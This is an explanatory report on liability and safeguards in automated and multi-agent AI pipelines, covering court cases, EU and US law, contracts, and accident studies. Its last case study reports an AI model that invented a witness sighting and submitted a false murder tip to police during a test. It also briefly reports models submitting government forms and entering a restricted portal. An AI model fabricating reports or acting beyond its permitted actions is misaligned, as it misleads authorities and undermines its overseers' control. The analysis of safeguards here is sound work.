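In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its website chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

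Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

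Moffatt needed only a screenshot to show the chatbot's mistake and did not have to explain why it happened. Air Canada offered no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline also lost two points for lack of evidence: it relied on contract terms without supplying them, and it did not show what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A court may draw similar conclusions if an insurer cannot produce the log of a disputed claim.

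Small-claims rulings do not bind other courts, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* comments that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small-claims court. The case also concerned a promise that a customer relied on, not a refusal. It would help the customer here more if the writer agent had told her that her policy covered a hotel while the roof was open. If she then spent $1,200 on a room and the policy did not cover hotels, she would have no claim under the policy, but she could try Moffatt's argument.

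A California statute, AB 316, has barred the same excuse since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The insurer, the vendor and the model developer would all lose that defence.

The statute does not give the customer a new right to sue, so she would still have to prove every element of the claim she brings. It also leaves the other defences in place. The vendor could still argue that its instruction did not cause the refusal, that nobody could have foreseen the refusal, or that the insurer was partly at fault for approving the instruction. The statute makes little difference to a claim for breach of contract, because an insurer that owes money under a policy owes it however the mistake arose.

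Under a narrower rule in Connecticut, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, as Smalley (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. No court has yet tested that claim.

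### Suing the vendor directly

The customer has no contract with the vendor or the model developer, and common-law courts are reluctant to make a company compensate strangers for purely financial loss. The vendor's closest legal parallel may be the independent adjuster, a firm that an insurer hires to assess claims. In *Sanchez v. Lindsey Morden* (1999), a California appeal court held that such a firm owed the insured customer no duty of care. Courts in some other American states have ruled the other way.

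Discrimination law can extend liability further, to companies that sell the software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the United States District Court for the Northern District of California considered a claim against a seller of recruitment software. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and been rejected each time. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggested to the court that no person had made the decision.

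Workday replied that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, which in law means someone who acts on the employer's behalf. She reasoned that a vendor can be liable if its customers have delegated to it a traditional employer function, such as rejecting applicants. A program that mechanically applied the employer's own criteria might not make its vendor an agent, but Workday's software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

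Lin tested the argument with an invented case. Suppose a vendor designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers that use it don't know. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so unless the vendor is liable as their agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Knowledge was similarly split in the roof claim, although nobody meant any harm.

The 2024 ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Workday also failed to have claims under California law thrown out. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November Workday asked the court to break up that group and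 to refuse permission for wider class actions, which could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday's main argument against the group is that, for most members, there is no evidence that the company's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, as membership requires. It adds that applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, but they show that a customer of the insurer who tried to sue the vendor would need records showing that the vendor's agent, rather than a person or some other program, decided her claim.

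The ruling may not apply to insurance, because it rests on the word "agent" in employment statutes. A court would have less basis for ruling the same way under a statute without that word.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties in advance instead of compensating people afterwards. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. The heaviest fall on the *provider*, which develops such a system and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. In the claims pipeline, the vendor would normally be the provider and the insurer the deployer.

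Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if the system poses a serious risk. Asking a claims handler to oversee the system without the photograph of the quote would be hard to reconcile with either article.

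Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and give the new provider the necessary information. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system generally needs a written agreement with the provider on what information and technical access the supplier will give.

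These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the delay leaves in place the transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people. A chatbot that asks customers about water damage therefore already has to make clear that it is a machine.

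Even after 2027, the roof claim would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. For insurance, the Act's list covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling home claims. If the insurer adapted the policy agent to set health insurance premiums, however, the system would become high-risk and the insurer would take on the provider's duties. A team that saw this as "just a configuration change" could fail to notice that its legal duties had changed.

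Breaking these duties can lead to fines, but the Act gives the customer no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

The customer would get more help from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where a contract makes such a decision necessary, the person can still demand human review and contest the result. A signature from someone who never looked at the case does not count as human involvement, according to guidance from European data protection authorities. In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the EU's highest court treated a credit agency's score as a decision in itself if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the policy agent's "not covered" might be the decision, even if a person sent the letter.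 The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Whether product liability covers the roof claim

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

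The directive doesn't reach the refused roof claim, because it compensates only certain kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data not used for work

The customer can recover financial losses that follow from one of these, but a refused payment is a financial loss on its own. The storm, not the software, damaged the roof. Her case would be a little stronger if she could not afford the repair and rain then ruined the ceiling, but she would have to persuade a court that the software, rather than the weather or her finances, had caused the ceiling damage.

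The directive matters more for pipelines that can hurt people. Suppose a kitchen has flooded, and the writer agent sends the customer a letter saying that it is safe to switch the electricity back on. The house then catches fire, and the damage comes to $100,000. This is damage to property, but the companies might argue that the letter was only wrong information, which the directive's preamble distinguishes from a product.

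If a court accepted that the software was defective, the customer could claim against the vendor as manufacturer of the pipeline, and against the model developer if the model was a defective component that made the pipeline defective. The insurer would also count as a manufacturer if it had built the pipeline for its own use, presented it as its own product under its own name, or substantially modified it outside the vendor's control and put it back into service.

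She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This could be very hard in a chain of agents, so the directive makes it easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

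A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the customer faces excessive technical difficulty even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions. She can win without anyone identifying the decisive step in the log, which matters because the best attribution methods often pick the wrong step.

The maker of a component, such as the model developer, is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the larger product or in the instructions given by that product's manufacturer. In the roof case, if the vendor told the agent to keep its letters short and the agent dropped the warning about electricity, the developer would cite that instruction in its defence. The vendor could try to show that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries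 may exclude this defence. A vendor that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the fault.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore has taken a softer approach with voluntary guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can do, require human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, and divide duties among the people and companies involved. These include senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users within a firm, as well as outside model developers and suppliers of agents and tools.

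The framework wouldn't get the customer her money either, but the insurer and the vendor could go through its roles and write down who does what before they sign a contract. If a case later depended on whether one of them had been careless, a court might also look at such guidance to decide what a careful company would have done.

### How contracts move the loss

The companies can agree by contract who finally pays. In an *indemnity*, one company promises to cover another's loss. A *liability cap* limits how much a company has to pay. Contracts can also exclude certain kinds of loss, guarantee a maximum error rate, or require a company to carry insurance so that it can pay what it owes.

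Suppose the instruction to keep notes short causes 100 wrong refusals before anyone notices, and the insurer has to pay $750,000 to correct them. Both sides accept that the vendor was 60% at fault, which would make its share $450,000. But the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or $120,000. The insurer bears the other $630,000, more than twice the $300,000 that matches its share of the fault. The insurer might still prefer this contract if a higher cap would have meant higher fees, but it would need to compare the costs before signing.

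The vendor has the same problem with the model developer. Developers commonly sell access on standard terms that promise little about accuracy and cap liability at the customer's recent fees, so a vendor that gives the insurer a generous indemnity may be unable to pass the loss on.

None of this binds the customer, because she never agreed to it. A contract generally creates duties only between the parties who made it, so the vendor's cap limits what the insurer can recover from the vendor but not what the insurer owes her. The product liability directive also prevents a company from using any contract term to limit its liability to the injured person. The customer did agree to the policy, so the insurer might include a clause there that disclaims errors by automated systems, but EU consumer law on unfair terms would probably make it unenforceable.

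The most valuable contract terms for the insurer may be non-financial. It needs access to the vendor's logs, help with replaying a failure, and notice of every change to a model or instruction. Without these, it may be unable to prove what share of a loss the vendor should bear, and an indemnity that depends on fault would be worth little.

### Joint or proportionate liability

When several companies cause the same harm, the law can divide liability in two main ways. Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can collect the whole amount from any of them, and that company must then seek contributions from the others. Under *proportionate liability*, each company owes only its own share.

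The difference shows when one of them cannot pay. In the $100,000 fire, suppose a court puts the vendor's share at 50%, the model developer's at 30% and the insurer's at 20%, and the vendor is bankrupt:

| | Customer receives | Developer pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint liability, customer sues the insurer | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |

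Joint liability protects the customer, who did not choose the vendor and could not have checked its finances. It is hard on the insurer, which pays more than three times its share. But the insurer chose the vendor, and the risk of having to pay the vendor's share gives it a reason to choose one that is solvent and insured.

The argument for proportionate liability is that it rewards care. A company that improves its own agents can expect to owe a smaller share of the damages, whereas under joint liability it may pay for another company's carelessness. This works only if a court can measure each company's share of the fault, and the evidence on failure attribution gives little reason to think it can. If the court assigns a share to the wrong company, that share might go unpaid, and the customer would bear the loss.

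Proportionate liability also doesn't always encourage care. In the earlier example, a company skipped a $20 check that would have prevented $70 of harm because it expected to pay only a quarter of any loss. Suppose instead that the court frees careful companies from liability altogether. If the other three have done their checks, a company that skips its own is the only one at fault and can expect to pay the full $70, so the $20 check is worth running. The same is true under joint liability, because the result depends on who is at fault rather than on how the shares are divided. The court needs to establish whether each company did its checks, which is much easier to determine from records than each company's percentage of causation.

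Joint liability therefore seems the better rule for pipelines. The injured customer gets paid first, and the companies, which hold the logs, then argue about who caused the harm and divide the liability. The product liability directive also makes the companies jointly liable and leaves the division to national law. It does not reduce their liability when an outsider's act contributed to the harm. Under the directive, a small software firm can get the manufacturer that uses its component to waive its right to recover from the firm, but the customer can still sue the firm.

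When several parties are at fault in California, they are jointly liable for economic losses such as repair bills and medical costs, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

For the refused roof claim, the choice between these rules mainly affects the insurer. It alone owes the customer the whole $7,500 under the policy, so it has to pay her now and may spend the next year trying to show how much of the mistake was the vendor's.

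## Testing the method on past accidents

The insurer is invented, so its failures fit the advice neatly. Documented accidents are a harder test. This section covers a trading firm's losses in 2012, two airliner crashes in 2018 and 2019, a death caused by a self-driving test car in 2018, and a false tip that an AI model sent to the police in 2026. For each case, it examines where the error began, how it travelled, which checkpoint could have stopped it, why that checkpoint did not, and who answered for the result. Only the last case involves a language model, but in all of them automated systems acted on bad information and safeguards failed to stop them.

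### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of orders that no customer had asked for. In 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million on the unwanted positions. The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets.

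The program was a router, which took customers' orders from earlier stages of Knight's system, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight had written new router code for a scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that day. To switch the new code on, its developers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. When Knight installed the new code in late July, a technician missed one of the eight servers, so the flag still started Power Peg there.

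Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. On 1 August, 212 customer orders with the flag reached the eighth server, which kept sending out new orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

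The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure. At Knight, this was arguably the decision in 2003 to leave the old code in place, but nobody at the time could have connected that decision with a stock exchange scheme nine years later. The missed server is a more useful answer because a second technician with a checklist could have found it in minutes. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

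Knight had another chance to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01 a.m., its system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody had a duty to respond, so the emails did not work as a checkpoint.

Most of Knight's controls applied before orders reached the router. No program compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would have been equivalent to the insurer's end check. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but breaching the limit did not stop the router. The positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost at once. Because the account also held positions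 from other sources, such a stop might sometimes have halted legitimate trading. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but they left the router running, and Power Peg started on those servers too. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

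Knight reviewed its controls in 2011. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A HAZOP team would have had to consider this, because "more orders than the customer requested" is an obvious deviation for a router. Later that year, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

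Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). That is less than 3% of what the accident had cost it. The order charged only the firm and did not name the technician. The SEC also found the chief executive's annual certification of the controls defective. The text he signed stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rules, not that its controls complied, and he had not noticed the difference.

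### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, one off Indonesia and the other in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both had a control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

The error in the Indonesian crash began in a repair workshop. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that a replacement sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was off by 21 degrees, and they could not confirm that engineers had tested it properly after installing it. The false reading activated MCAS and set off several cockpit warnings, much as one stuck gauge affected all three alarms at Buncefield. Whenever the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again. A false sensor reading also activated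 MCAS on the Ethiopian flight.

Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. Software can switch MCAS off when their readings disagree, as Boeing's later redesign does, even though two readings alone are not enough to determine which sensor is wrong. The aircraft was also supposed to warn pilots of a disagreement, but the warning did not work on Lion Air's aircraft because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display that the airline had not bought.

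Boeing had treated the pilots as the checkpoint. Its safety assessment assumed they would recognise unwanted movements and correct them within seconds, yet their manuals did not explain MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced all the warnings that a failed sensor would set off, so Boeing had tested pilots on an easier problem than the one crews later faced.

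The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. Their written report left out this step and one of the most important warnings, so the engineers and the next crew had an incomplete account of the problem. A structured handover might have preserved both facts.

Certification was meant to catch weaknesses in the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's employees approve some work on its behalf, and delegated much of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing. During development, Boeing increased the distance that MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA officials still relied on the earlier description when they made decisions about pilot training. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that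 this delegation created conflicts of interest and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate. Delegation saves a regulator time, but reviewers are not independent when their employer needs the approval.

The FAA had another chance after the first crash. In December 2018, one of its analyses estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had already issued instructions to pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crash happened three months after the analysis.

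Boeing was held accountable mainly through payments. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. The Justice Department later found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected a proposed guilty plea. In November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the department's request, after Boeing agreed to a new package of payments and safety spending worth over $1.1 billion. He doubted that dismissal served the public interest but decided he could not refuse the request. Relatives asked an appeals court to intervene.

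No individual has been convicted. Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, a former chief technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The former chief executive paid $1 million to settle a civil case about statements to investors, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. No one was criminally tried for the decision to make MCAS depend on one sensor.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

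On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The NTSB's 2019 report traces the error through the car's software. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and could have stopped in about three seconds of hard braking. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's way. This resembles a hand-off in which one agent passes on its latest conclusion without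 the history behind it.

The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, so the car did not warn Vasquez until 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active, using 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

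That left Vasquez as the last checkpoint, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its driver supervision and its lack of measures against complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and managers rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras.

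Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, which had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case is often cited as an example of a moral crumple zone, but the term fits only partly because Vasquez had a real chance to brake. She could fairly be asked to answer for looking away, and Uber for making one bored person its main protection against software that could not handle a pedestrian in the middle of the road. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, began monitoring drivers' attention and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

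### The false tip to Philadelphia police, 2026

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic, which makes the model, had instructed it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages was on a police site that asks the public for information about murders.

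The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions," according to Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

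This was a specification gap, but the model also made an error. Inventing a witness account is wrong whether or not the instructions mention forms, and a careful reader of those instructions might have counted a false murder tip as "destructive". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, one of which is submitting a sensitive form when the model "should not have".

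A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Fortune mentions another case in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A program that blocked submissions to real websites during tests would not have depended on how the model read its instructions. Anthropic could also have run the task on copies of websites, where a submitted form would have reached nobody.

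The model sent the tip directly to the police site without any check by Anthropic. The site's records marked it as spam, and investigators never received it. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it reported as minimal. For the tip, that was partly luck, because the only filter that worked was the recipient's, which Anthropic did not control.

Detection took much longer than notification. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. Like Knight's 97 emails, the logs contained the evidence all along but were of no use until someone examined them. Notice was similarly late in Australia. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare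 Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September that a model had entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on 18 June.

Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic representatives. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites, began changing its training, and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these."

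By Bovens's test, Anthropic gave an explanation and the police passed judgement on it. The consequences were bad publicity and restrictions the company imposed on itself. The published accounts mention no penalty and do not identify anyone at Anthropic whose job was to review the logs.

### What four failures cannot show

This section covers only cases that ended in accidents, so it cannot show how often the same weaknesses do no harm. According to the SEC, Knight ran its router without adequate controls for more than a year before the accident. Its staff may have ignored many similar emails on days when nothing went wrong. To measure how much a second technician reduces the risk, researchers would need to compare firms that use one with firms that don't, including firms that never had an accident.

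Hindsight also makes the missing checkpoint look obvious. The insurer reran the refused roof claim with one step changed, but apart from Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, nobody has done the same for these failures. The suggested remedies are therefore mostly untested judgements.

The cases are too few and too different to support a rule about who gets blamed. Vasquez has a criminal record, while the SEC's order does not name Knight's technician. The difference may be because she was sitting at the controls, or because someone died in Tempe and nobody died at Knight.

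The 2026 incidents alone also do not test whether errors spread from one agent to another. The Philadelphia tip came from one model doing one task. It supports the advice about specification gaps, irreversible actions and logs, but provides no evidence about repair rates or long chains. In the three older cases, errors did pass between stages, but those stages were ordinary software, sensors and people.

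The last row of the table lists the design steps that would plausibly have changed each outcome. The case for an automatic stop at Knight is especially strong because the stop would have limited the loss whatever had caused the excess orders. Blocking form submissions would almost certainly have prevented the Philadelphia tip, but it would also have prevented any test that needed to submit a real form. Reading the logs daily would only have shortened the delay.

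| | Knight Capital | Boeing 737 MAX | Uber in Tempe | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error began | A technician missed one server, which still had old code | A sensor gave a false reading | Software could not settle on what Herzberg was | Instructions did not rule out forms, and the model invented a sighting |
| How it travelled | The router kept filling orders that were already complete | MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down | Each new label discarded her earlier path, which delayed the response | The model submitted the form directly to the police site |
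| Checkpoint that could have stopped it | A second technician, the emails or a position limit | A comparison of both sensors, the pilots or certification | Volvo's emergency braking or the safety driver | A block on submitting forms |
| Why it did not | Nobody had to review the installation or read the emails, and the limit did not stop trading | MCAS used one sensor, pilots lacked information, and the FAA relied heavily on Boeing | Uber had disabled the braking, and the driver was looking at her phone | Anthropic had no such block in place |
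| Who answered | The firm, with a $12 million penalty | Boeing, mainly through settlements; no individual was convicted | The driver, with three years' probation; prosecutors did not charge Uber | Anthropic, through a public report and its own restrictions |
| Design steps that would plausibly have changed the outcome | Stop the router automatically when positions exceed a limit, and have a second person check each installation | Switch MCAS off when the sensors disagree, and have independent reviewers reassess any increase in its power | Keep emergency braking on, retain an object's path when its label changes, and monitor the driver's attention | Test on copies of websites, or require approval before any real submission |
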